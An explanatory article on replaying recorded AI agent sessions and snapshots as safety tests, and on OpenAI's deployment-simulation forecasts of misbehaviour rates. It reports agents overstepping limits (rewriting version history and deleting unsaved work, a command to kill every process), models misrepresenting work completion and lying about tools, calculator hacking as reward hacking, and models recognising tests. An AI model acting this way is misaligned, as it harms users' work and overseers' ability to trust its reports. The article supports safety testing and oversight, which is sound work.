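# Replaying real deployment traces and environment snapshots to test the safety of AI agents

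## What does it mean to replay a real agent session as a safety test?

Replay testing of AI agents means taking a record of what an agent did for a real user and putting a different model, or different safeguards, into the same situation. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database, usually over many steps. Developers already record those steps to monitor agents and diagnose failures, and they can use the same records as tests. Before releasing a new model, a developer can check what it does in a situation that has already come up in practice, instead of inventing one.

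Programmers have long debugged ordinary software by recording an execution and reproducing it exactly. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) applies this method to agents and explains why exact reproduction is harder for them. A language model can give different answers to the same input, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Tools read files and databases that have changed since the recording, and retries change how many times a step runs. Most of the direct evidence on replay as a safety test for agents dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from OpenAI's reports on its own models.

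### An example: freeing disk space

In this invented session, a software team's build server, a machine that compiles and tests the team's code, has a nearly full disk. A developer asks an agent to free some space. The agent lists two directories, one with old log files and one with a 40-gigabyte cache from earlier builds. It deletes the cache and reports that the disk has room again.

The *trace* of this session is the full record, in order, of the developer's request, everything the model wrote, the three commands it sent (the tool calls) and what the server returned for each (the tool responses). *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) instead counts each turn of a conversation as a separate trace. Logs also differ in how much they contain. Those in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform, include the model's intermediate reasoning as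 well as its tool calls. The model that produced the session is the *logging model*.

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of the state the agent worked on, here the server's disk as it stood when the developer made the request. For a programming task, it is usually the code repository at one commit (one saved version), plus any files that the version history leaves out. Of the disk's contents, the trace shows only the two directories that the agent listed, whereas the snapshot includes every directory but not the developer's request or anything the agent did. A *fixture* is a stored package of the snapshot, the request, and the agent's tools and permissions, which lets the team start a test from this point any number of times.

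Some months later, the team wants to try a new model, the *candidate model*, before giving it access to the server. The team keeps the trace up to the second directory listing, discards the rest and lets the candidate continue. The part they keep is the *prefix*, and generating a new response from it in place of the old one is *resampling*. After the second listing, the logging model deleted the cache, but the candidate requests the contents of a third directory, which the logging model never opened.

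The trace holds no response to that command, so the test cannot continue unless someone supplies one. This is the point of *divergence*. It is not yet clear whether the candidate has done better or worse, because it may be checking whether a running build still needs the cache or looking for more files to delete.

Where the team cuts the trace also affects what they learn. If the prefix ends with the developer's request, the candidate decides for itself where to look. If it ends after the second listing, the logging model has already made some of those choices, and the test measures how the candidate finishes the work.

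### Four forms of replay

The word "replay" covers several procedures that answer different questions.

| Form | What is fixed | What runs live | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Every model output and tool response | The surrounding code, or a monitor that reads the session | Does the code still handle this session? Would the monitor raise an alarm? |
| Resampling from a prefix | Everything up to the chosen point | The candidate model's next response | What does the candidate do next in this situation? |
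| Partial replay | Selected model outputs or tool responses | The remaining components | Does a changed component work on real inputs? |
| Complete rerun from a snapshot | The starting state and the opening request | The model, the tools and sometimes a simulated user | What does the agent do over the whole task? |

A full replay runs no agent model, so it can't show how a candidate would behave. It can still test a monitor, a program (often another language model) that reads a session and flags dangerous actions. The disk-space team could feed the old trace to a new monitor and see whether it flags the deletion.

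Full replay, which serves every output from the record, is the wrong choice for testing a repaired tool because the tool's code never runs. One of six small incidents that Chawla and Koul built shows the problem. A trading tool receives a request for about $1,000 of stock, mistakes the dollar amount for a number of shares, and sells 1,000 shares worth roughly $190,000. The repaired tool has a cap that blocks the sale, but full replay fails both versions because it returns the recorded sale each time.

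Partial replay removes this fault by sending the model's recorded command to the live tool, which runs its new code. These tests correctly classified both the faulty and the repaired code in all six incidents. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents and the tests together and used simulated models, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how many faults it would catch in a working product. In the disk-space case, the team could send the recorded delete command to a new deletion tool that refuses to remove files in use. They would have to run it on a disposable copy of the disk because the tool could delete real files.

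A replay can also run the model live and take the tool responses from the record. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, call this mock replay and propose running it over batches of past investigations to compare one model with another. They had not yet published full results. But recorded responses are enough only while the new model sends the same commands as the old one, and the candidate on the build server sends a different command at the first step.

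OpenAI's deployment simulation, a method for forecasting how often a candidate model will misbehave, is based on resampling a single response. In an ordinary chat, that response is text that a grader can judge as it stands. An agent may need many tool responses before it finishes its turn, so resampling one response only postpones the problem of missing tool responses. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a single agent session can depend on hundreds of tool calls.

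A complete rerun restores the snapshot and runs everything after the request live. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns recorded programming sessions into such tasks. Each task has a fixed software environment and a simulated user who steps in only when conditions taken from the original session are met. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses the same sessions but starts some tasks at a later user message, so the agent receives the earlier turns as history and continues live from there. Both projects measure how well agents write code rather than how safely they act.

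*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI rebuilt a small set of internal environments in which a model had taken unwanted actions, then ran the model there again under new safeguards. It adds that the model may not attempt the same action each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. A single rerun without the unwanted action is therefore weak evidence that the fault is gone.

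### Why developers want real sessions

Most safety tests start from situations that someone wrote, generated or picked for difficulty. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues object to relying on these tests for three reasons: they may miss many of the uses that provoke bad behaviour, they draw on a distorted sample of possible inputs, and models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. The researchers all work at OpenAI and are arguing for their own method, but the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, supports the point about distortion. It describes a set of tests built around cases that existing models handled badly, and says that the error rates do not represent average use. Such a test set is useful for comparing models on hard cases, but it doesn't measure how often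 users will encounter a failure.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise a test as a test, or its stated belief that it is in one. It matters because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's alignment blog reports that such awareness has already influenced the results of some tests. A prompt laid out like an exam question is easier to recognise as a test than a developer's hurried complaint about a full disk, but whether replayed sessions pass for ordinary use has to be measured.

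Real sessions are also messy in ways that matter for safety. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. Some users made vague requests and left the decisions to the agent, and others changed their goal partway through. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted or objected after about half of all prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Most written benchmarks give complete instructions at the start and include no user who can object.

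Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for breakdowns in 20,574 sessions, including an earlier release of SWE-chat. They counted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or objected to its work. In about 11% of these, the agent had acted before gathering enough information about the project. An agent that deletes a cache after looking in two directories takes the same risk. In 10%, the agent had gone beyond what the developer asked for. One agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. Invented test projects seldom contain unfinished work that an agent could destroy.

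Tools fail in real sessions too, and Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misbehaviour. In one of OpenAI's reruns, for example, every shell command had hung, and the agent issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out before it took effect.

Replaying ordinary sessions is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. Only 11 of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found involved hard-to-reverse damage to a system, about one for every 1,900 sessions. A developer who replayed a thousand sessions chosen at random might well find none. OpenAI therefore presents replay as an addition to adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. It does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

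### Three difficulties

A replay may not be able to get the same responses from the outside world that the original session would have got. The build server has kept running since then, and its third directory may have changed or been deleted, so listing it today may not return what the candidate would have seen on the day. A disk snapshot solves this for files, but not for calls to a service on another machine or for tools whose answers depend on the time of day. Williams and colleagues write that rebuilding the exact outside state can be infeasible in practice, but that connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast.

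The log is also not a representative sample of what agents do. The programmers in SWE-chat had chosen to install a logging tool and publish their sessions, and Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. Tang and colleagues warn that their data under-represents private projects and work inside companies. A recorded session can also leave out important events. If the deleted cache turned out to be needed and the developer restored it by hand without mentioning it, the trace would still end with the agent's report of success, and anyone replaying it would think the deletion was harmless.

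Finally, a trace can contain sensitive information because it copies whatever the agent read. On a build server, that might include colleagues' names, an unannounced product or a password in a configuration file. People who collect sessions have taken different views of what permission they need. For their main experiments on chat, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. *AgentLogs* gathers 635,886 sessions from public repositories without asking developers to opt in. Chawla and Koul remove secrets and personal data before storing anything, which lowers the privacy risk but can alter the test. Suppose the third directory on the build server was named after a customer, and a privacy filter replaced the name with random letters. The candidate would then lose the clue that might have led a careful agent to leave the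 directory alone.

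## How is a recorded session turned into a test that can be run again?

The trace from the build server shows what one agent did, but it isn't enough to test the candidate model. The team also needs a copy of the environment the agent worked in, a point at which the candidate takes over, and a rule for deciding whether it passed. These must all stay the same between runs, or the team can't tell whether a new result comes from the new model or from a change in the test. Most published methods come from work on debugging agents or measuring how well they write code, but a safety test needs the same parts.

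### Recording the session

Chronicle, the software that Chawla and Koul built, records an agent at its *boundaries*, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. A second run can differ from the first at these points. A developer marks each boundary with one line of code. Every time the program crosses it, Chronicle saves an *envelope* with the input, the output, and details such as the model version and its settings. Chronicle labels envelopes by name and order, and they cannot be changed once saved. The disk-space session would produce four envelopes for the model (three commands and the final report) and three for the tools.

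An envelope leaves out what happened inside the tool. This doesn't matter if the tool's output depends only on the recorded input, but a tool that reads a clock or a database can return a different output for the same input next time. Chronicle also can't control a variable call that nobody marked, so that call runs live during the replay. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025), an earlier proposal to record agents' work so that other agents could reuse it, lists the completeness of the recording as an open question.

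Time and storage are not much of a reason to record less. Chronicle added about 23 microseconds per crossing and stored at most 1.44 kilobytes. When Chawla and Koul timed a small model on a laptop, they couldn't distinguish the delay from the ordinary variation between calls, which took about three seconds each.

### How Chronicle replays a run

In Chronicle's version of partial replay, called *cut-point replay*, the developer chooses which crossings run live. To test the deletion tool that refuses to remove files in use, the team could take the two directory listings and the model's first three outputs from the record. They could then run the new tool live on the recorded delete command and let the model respond to the refusal.

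*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of fault reports about agents, recommends saving the model response that triggered a fault as well as the user's message. If the team replayed only the message, the model might never send the delete command, and the new tool would go untested.

New code may also follow a different path through the program. Chronicle answers the first call to a recorded boundary with that boundary's first envelope, the second call with the second envelope, and so on. If the code makes more or fewer calls than the original run, the replay stops with an error. This *call-count check* keeps a test from passing on answers that no longer fit, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of calls. If the new code listed the build server's two directories in reverse order, the count would still be two, and each request would return the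 other directory's contents. Chawla and Koul say a check on order would be easy to add, but the version they tested lacks one. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an error that a recorded tool raised, which is a serious gap for safety work because tool failures often trigger misbehaviour.

On the six small incidents described earlier, cut-point tests always distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code, and they also passed 30 harmless rewordings. But a test that catches one known fault may miss others, so Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Software testers call each altered version a *mutant* and say a test *kills* it if the verdict changes.

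| Result for the 192 mutants | Cut-point tests | Every output from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 51 | 0 |
| Survived | 141 | 192 |

Replaying every output caught no mutants because the altered code never ran. The cut-point tests missed 141 mutants, but none of them let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these, 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check, such as a status label. No test built from these recordings could have caught the other 110. For example, suppose a guard blocks refunds above $100 and the recording contains a refund of $5,000. A mutant that also blocks refunds of exactly $100 makes the same decision on that recording, so only another input would expose it.

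The mutants come from the same self-written incidents and use a simulated model, so they too are evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how many faults the method would find in a deployed agent. Each incident also has only three steps, with no loops or retries. A real model might respond to a blocked deletion by trying another command.

### What a snapshot of a coding session contains

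A candidate that runs live needs a machine to act on. For a coding session, a usable snapshot has at least the following parts.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The right commit | The agent sees code from before or after the request, and may find the work already done. |
| Untracked files | Local data and unfinished work are missing, so the agent cannot damage them. |
| Dependencies (the packages and programs the code relies on) | The build fails, and the agent spends the session repairing the installation. |
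| Environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) | Programs stop or connect to the wrong service. |
| The clock | A request to delete logs older than 30 days selects different files. |
| Database contents | Queries return nothing, and a destructive query has nothing to destroy. |
| Permissions | The agent can delete files that were out of its reach, or meets refusals that the first agent did not. |
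| Running programs | No build is using the cache, so deleting it is always safe. |

Several of these omissions make a dangerous agent look safe, and a team may not notice because the test still runs. Copying too much can also cause problems. If the environment variables include a working password, the candidate may change a live database. A code repository may contain the later commits in which someone solved the task. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two language models, describes deleting those commits from test environments so that agents couldn't exploit them.

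Dependencies are hard to identify because developers use programs that their projects don't list. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built 242 coding tasks from the SWE-chat recordings. For 179 of them, a search of the recorded commands and the developers' messages found at least one program missing from the project's own list, most often GitHub's command-line tool. Packages also change after the session. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026), a test of how well models update old code, uses a package index filtered by date, so the installer finds only versions that existed on a chosen day. OpenAI has also used code containers matched to the time of a session.

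A copy of the files doesn't include running programs. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down agents' idle workspaces and rebuilds them later from files. The system does this only if no later step depends on a background program, an open network connection or a live shell session. *Planarian* (2026) also saves running programs, but only those inside the agent's container, an isolated environment on one machine, so the snapshot doesn't include services running elsewhere.

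### Rebuilding a snapshot that nobody saved

Many traces come with no snapshot. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) start from 20,000 anonymised sessions with coding agents and try to reconstruct the users' files and software from the traces. Their system, a group of AI agents, restores any file content that appears in the trace and fills gaps by inference or from public sources. It also removes files the session created and returns edited files to their earlier state.

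No original survives for comparison, so the system tests the copy by running the recorded tool calls in it, in order. A model compares each new result with the recorded one and gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. The average over all scored calls is the *replay score*. The agents use low-scoring calls to identify which files or packages to repair, then rerun the whole sequence. The mean score was 0.9175. Human reviewers also inspected the files, and the workspace acceptance rate was 82.6%. Shi and colleagues report that some finished tasks still lacked essential files.

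For a safety test, the replay score is limited because it covers only what the first agent touched. On the build server, a reconstruction could score a perfect 1 even if it lacked the third directory, where the candidate looks first. An average can also hide one badly wrong response among many good ones. Claude Opus 4.6 ran both the agents that rebuilt the environments and the one that scored them, so the scorer may share their mistakes.

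Reconstruction also favours self-contained work. Shi and colleagues kept 129 tasks and excluded sessions that depended on private inputs they couldn't recover, services requiring a login, or remote and internal systems. Lu and colleagues started with 5,851 sessions and also removed tasks that needed outside credentials. An agent with access to such systems can do damage beyond its own workspace, so these exclusions remove some of the sessions a safety team would most want to test.

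### Keeping the irrelevant surroundings

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, has an agent called Bits Investigation that looks for the causes of failures in customers' computer systems. According to Barton, in *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, the company first tried to test the agent by rerunning live investigations, but this failed because the systems kept changing and the monitoring data expired.

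Datadog's team then built a stored test for each incident, consisting of the cause of the failure, which the agent never sees, and a "world snapshot". The snapshot preserves the queries that lead to the relevant measurements, logs and events, along with their structure, instead of the raw data. Early snapshots contained only signals connected to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations, where it also had to work through unrelated services and background errors. Datadog therefore widened the snapshots to include components that shared a team or platform with the failing one or had a similar name.

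The company couldn't widen many of the old snapshots because the original data had expired. It discarded those tests and generated new ones, which reduced the number of tests by 35% and the pass rate by roughly 11%. Barton says the new tests predict how the agent performs in production, but he publishes no figures comparing the two. Bits also uses customer feedback to help write the answers that Datadog grades it against, so it may repeat its own errors in them. People review the cases in which confidence is low.

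Datadog was measuring diagnosis, but the lesson also applies to safety. If the build-server snapshot contained only the logs and the cache, the candidate would have almost nothing valuable to delete by mistake. So the team has to save the other directories when it records the session, before it knows which will matter.

### Choosing where the new agent starts

It is simplest to start the test at the user's first message, because the snapshot then matches the conversation. Starting later requires the files as they stood at that point. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a safety test that adds shutdown instructions to recorded tasks, uses 50 SWE-chat sessions and cuts them partway through. It restores a saved version of each repository, but not the exact files at the cut. A candidate may therefore read in the conversation that it has edited a file and then find the file unedited. Any strange behavior after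 that may be due to the mismatch.

A team can avoid the mismatch by rerunning the recorded commands up to the cut, provided the commands produce the same state again. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, measured how often this holds for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by mouse and keyboard. They were studying whether such agents can undo mistakes and needed starting states they could reach reliably, so they replayed each successful series of actions three times and kept it only if it succeeded every time.

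Only 64.4% of the cases passed this filter, and the share depended heavily on which agent produced them. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, 1,921 of 2,733 cases from Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed, but only 227 of 1,277 from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller open model. All the cases came from benchmark tasks on isolated machines. Sessions from real users' computers, with their updates and network connections, may well replay less reliably.

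Two states can differ even when their screens match. Bang and colleagues give the example of a hidden settings file that has changed. To decide whether an agent has really returned to an earlier state, they compare the screens, then run the remaining recorded actions and check that the task still succeeds. This catches hidden differences that affect those actions, but not differences that affect only other actions, such as one the candidate might choose.

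### Deciding what counts as a pass

A *structural assertion* is a rule that an ordinary program can check against a trace. It can cover which tool the agent called, what arguments it passed, or whether a guard refused the action. For the build server, the rule might be that the agent must not delete a file that a running build has open. The check needs no model and always gives the same result on the same trace. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* proposes running such checks automatically whenever developers change an agent's code.

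The pass/fail rule covers only the cases its writer thought of. A rule that searches the trace for delete commands misses an agent that empties the files instead, so inspecting the disk afterwards is safer. An agent that does nothing would also pass, so the team needs a second rule requiring the agent to free some space. In the talk *From Agent Traces to Agent Simulations*, Feyzkhanov (2026), a manager at Snorkel AI, which builds such tests, recommends checking before using any test that a known good solution passes and that the untouched starting state fails.

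Lu and colleagues add mutants to these trials, each breaking one requirement of the task. Their first sets of tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants. Some tests also rejected correct solutions because they differed from the original developer's. On 30 tasks whose tests needed revision, the first versions rejected 68% of one model's correct solutions and 81% of another's. Revision reduced these shares to 34% and 49%, but the tests then accepted more incorrect solutions. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified the solutions as correct or incorrect, so the percentages depend on its classifications.

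Some questions can't be reduced to a rule of this kind, such as whether an agent looked carefully enough before deleting the cache or misled the developer about what it did. Answering them usually requires a person or a *model grader*, a language model that reads the trace and applies written criteria. A grader can recognise harmful actions that nobody listed in advance, but it can also misread a trace or change its verdict, so the team has to compare its judgements with human ones. Shi and colleagues' grader agreed with the human reference on whether a piece of software was usable 93.0% of the time, about as often as human reviewers did. Agreement on finer grades was less consistent, and none of the grades concerned safety. Chronicle also includes a model grader, but its verdicts are only advisory, and Chawla and Koul didn't measure its reliability.

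The two methods work together when the final report contains a factual claim. A grader can pick out the agent's statement that the disk has room again, and a program can compare that statement with the amount of free space.

The pass condition also has to specify how many times the candidate runs. When Lu and colleagues ran each coding agent three times on each task, 22.8% of the agent-task pairs produced both passes and failures. For an action as hard to reverse as deleting a colleague's work, one failed run out of three should count as failing the test.

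### Noticing that a fixture has gone stale

A fixture can stop working even if nobody edits it. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. About a third of the tasks (28) needed repair. In 43% of those, something outside the task had changed, such as a package version, a public web service or the content of a page. The auditors removed the outside dependency where they could and otherwise pinned it to one version.

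Much of this decay comes from storing instructions for building the environment instead of the finished environment. A Dockerfile, the usual set of instructions for building a container, may download different packages each time someone runs it. *Taming the Drift* (2026) classified 1,040 causes of Dockerfile failures and traced 65.4% to the application's dependencies and build process. Lu and colleagues store the finished container and check it with the network off, which shows whether its build and tests still need anything from outside.

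To catch the remaining cases, a team can repeat the trials with the known solution and the untouched state before each round of testing. If the known solution used to pass and now fails, the fixture has changed. Unstable tests can also make the known solution fail by chance, so *BeyondSWE* (2026), another coding benchmark, ran each task's tests five times and discarded tasks with inconsistent results.

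Even an intact fixture can go out of date when the product changes. For example, if the team replaces the build server's deletion command with one that asks for confirmation, the old trace describes a tool that no agent uses any more. Chronicle's call-count check flags some of these changes, and Chawla and Koul advise recording the session again. This is easy for a routine request but may be impossible after an incident, because the model may not repeat its mistake. The team then has to adapt the old recording by hand or retire the test.

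## Can replayed conversations forecast how often a new model will misbehave?

A fixture shows what a candidate model does in one recorded situation, but before release a developer also wants to know how often the model will misbehave across millions of conversations. Deployment simulation estimates this by resampling one response in each of many thousands of real conversations and counting the bad responses. Williams and colleagues published the main test of the method in June 2026. They used ChatGPT conversations, in which the model sometimes calls a tool such as a web browser, so most of their results concern single responses rather than an agent's work over many steps.

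Three of the researchers had described a forerunner of the method, called "production evaluations", in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that earlier work could predict whether a rate of misbehaviour would rise very sharply. The company then piloted the method on GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026.

### From a sample to a forecast

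Call the model that people use now Y and the candidate X. The method has five steps.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y and keep the prefix that ends with each one.
2. X writes the next response to each of these prefixes, in a setting as close to the real product as the researchers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
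4. The researchers add any important new kind to their list, write instructions for a model grader in each category, and freeze those instructions. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with X and compare the results with the forecast.

In the notation of Williams and colleagues, r_c(X → Y) is the rate of category c when X completes prefixes from Y, and r_c(X) is the rate in X's own real use. The forecast is simply

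r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y).

The arrow points from the model that writes the response to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes, so 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 continues conversations that users had with GPT-5.2.

Replayed conversations approximate a new model's behavior in deployment only if users bring it similar conversations and the test setting behaves like the product. The replay also stops after one response, so it misses anything that happens because users react differently to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

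### The data and the two baselines

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from OpenAI staff, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The ChatGPT forecasts therefore don't cover the sessions most like the build-server example.

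The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, sexual content, and encouraging users to depend emotionally on the model. The other nine concern deception and similar faults. They include "lying about tools", which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, and "misrepresenting work completion", which means claiming to have finished a task without doing so. An agent could do either in its final report to a developer.

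Most of these behaviours are rare. GPT-5.4's measured rates ran from about 2 to about 320 per 100,000 responses. On that scale, a forecast that is wrong by 10 per 100,000 may be trivial for one category and useless for another, so the researchers compare rates by division. The *multiplicative error* is the larger of the forecast and the real rate divided by the smaller:

error = max(forecast / real, real / forecast).

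If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. A category with no cases would put a zero in this ratio, so the researchers calculate the rate for K cases in N responses as (K + ½) / (N + 1).

The researchers compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first uses Challenging Prompts, the set of hard cases from OpenAI's system cards, which covers only nine of the content categories. To convert scores on this set into rates of misbehavior in ordinary use, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales for each category, relating the test scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to their real rates, and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate. Each line is fitted to only three points. The second baseline assumes the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did.

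### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

The nine content categories and three successive releases give 27 cases in which the researchers could compare deployment simulation with Challenging Prompts.

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

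The simulation did clearly better on large changes. On small ones, both methods were close to guessing, and there may have been little to predict. The rate of unsafe answers about self-harm, for example, went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The extremism category accounts for much of the gap in the first row. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so the test showed a tie at every release, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. The simulation still deserves some credit for its extremism results, because a large sample of ordinary conversations can reveal a change that a small set of hard prompts no longer brings out. But the real rates of extremist content never exceeded 5 per 100,000.

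The simulation got the direction of one large change wrong. It predicted that the rate of sexual content would fall in GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Challenging Prompts also got the direction wrong. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, Williams and colleagues report that the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes correctly. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but produced all the others after the fact.

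### How close were the rates?

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5 over the three releases. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the correlation mostly reflects whether the forecasts put common behaviours above rare ones, and common behaviours tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of just under 0.9 both for the simulation's forecasts and for forecasts that simply repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

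Single categories are more informative. The following selection includes the best and worst GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
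| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The method's best result was its forecast for lying about tools. The rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been badly wrong, but the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. For emotional reliance, the method forecast a slight drop from GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate rose two and a half times.

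For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues used a score called negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. With a forecast rate p and K flagged responses out of N, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. Their first hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change on the average of this score. It had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was no better (p = 0.66), so the results don't support the hypothesis. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were really better.

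The average depends heavily on a few frequent behaviours. Excluding fabricated facts would have shifted the average in the simulation's favour, while excluding lying about tools would have made the simulation's total deficit about two and a half times as large.

Williams and colleagues explain the result in two ways: GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and their pipeline has a constant bias that matters most when little changes. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where it changed less. But the first comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only categories where assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

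Misbehavior rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI changed its models' instructions during those periods. Even a perfect simulation of one month's conversations could therefore fail to predict the next month's rate.

### Two preregistrations and a correction

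A preregistration is a dated record of a study's predictions and how they will be tested, which researchers file before seeing the results. It matters here because researchers can adjust a simulation in many ways. If they knew the real rates, they could choose adjustments that happened to reproduce those rates, even without meaning to.

Williams and colleagues filed two sets of forecasts. The first is dated 6 March 2026, and they say it preceded the release of GPT-5.4. But the system card is dated 5 March, and the measurement period began on 12 March, seven days after release, so the filing and the release fell within about a day of each other. Their exact order hardly matters, because the conversations used to judge the forecasts had not yet taken place.

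The team then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The measurement period had already ended, but the researchers report that nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. They call these forecasts "outcome-blinded" and acknowledge that they didn't produce them entirely before deployment. Readers have to trust that the team hadn't seen the results, which wouldn't be necessary for a forecast filed before release. OpenAI's summary for general readers calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered and doesn't mention the April revision.

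After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. One was a bug in the code that estimated rates from Challenging Prompts, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look much worse than it was.

| Version | Simulation better than assuming no change | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts |
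|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat Challenging Prompts, seemed well supported in April, but after the corrections it only just met the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The test calculates how often the simulation's average advantage would be at least this large if the advantage in each category were equally likely to favour either method. Nine categories allow 512 arrangements, and 24 of them are at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one, which gives a p-value of 0.047. A small change in one or two categories could raise it above 0.05.

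Both corrections worsened the simulation's results, so the researchers probably didn't choose them to improve their result. Williams and colleagues still warn against calling the final p-value a confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the March forecasts were made before the conversations they were meant to predict, and they failed both tests.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. An audit of the real conversations found none. This result supports the hypothesis only if the audit catches any new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and the evidence that it does comes from a single case.

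### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this *calculator hacking* and class it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, and that it is the only significant new kind the company knows of in these ChatGPT conversations.

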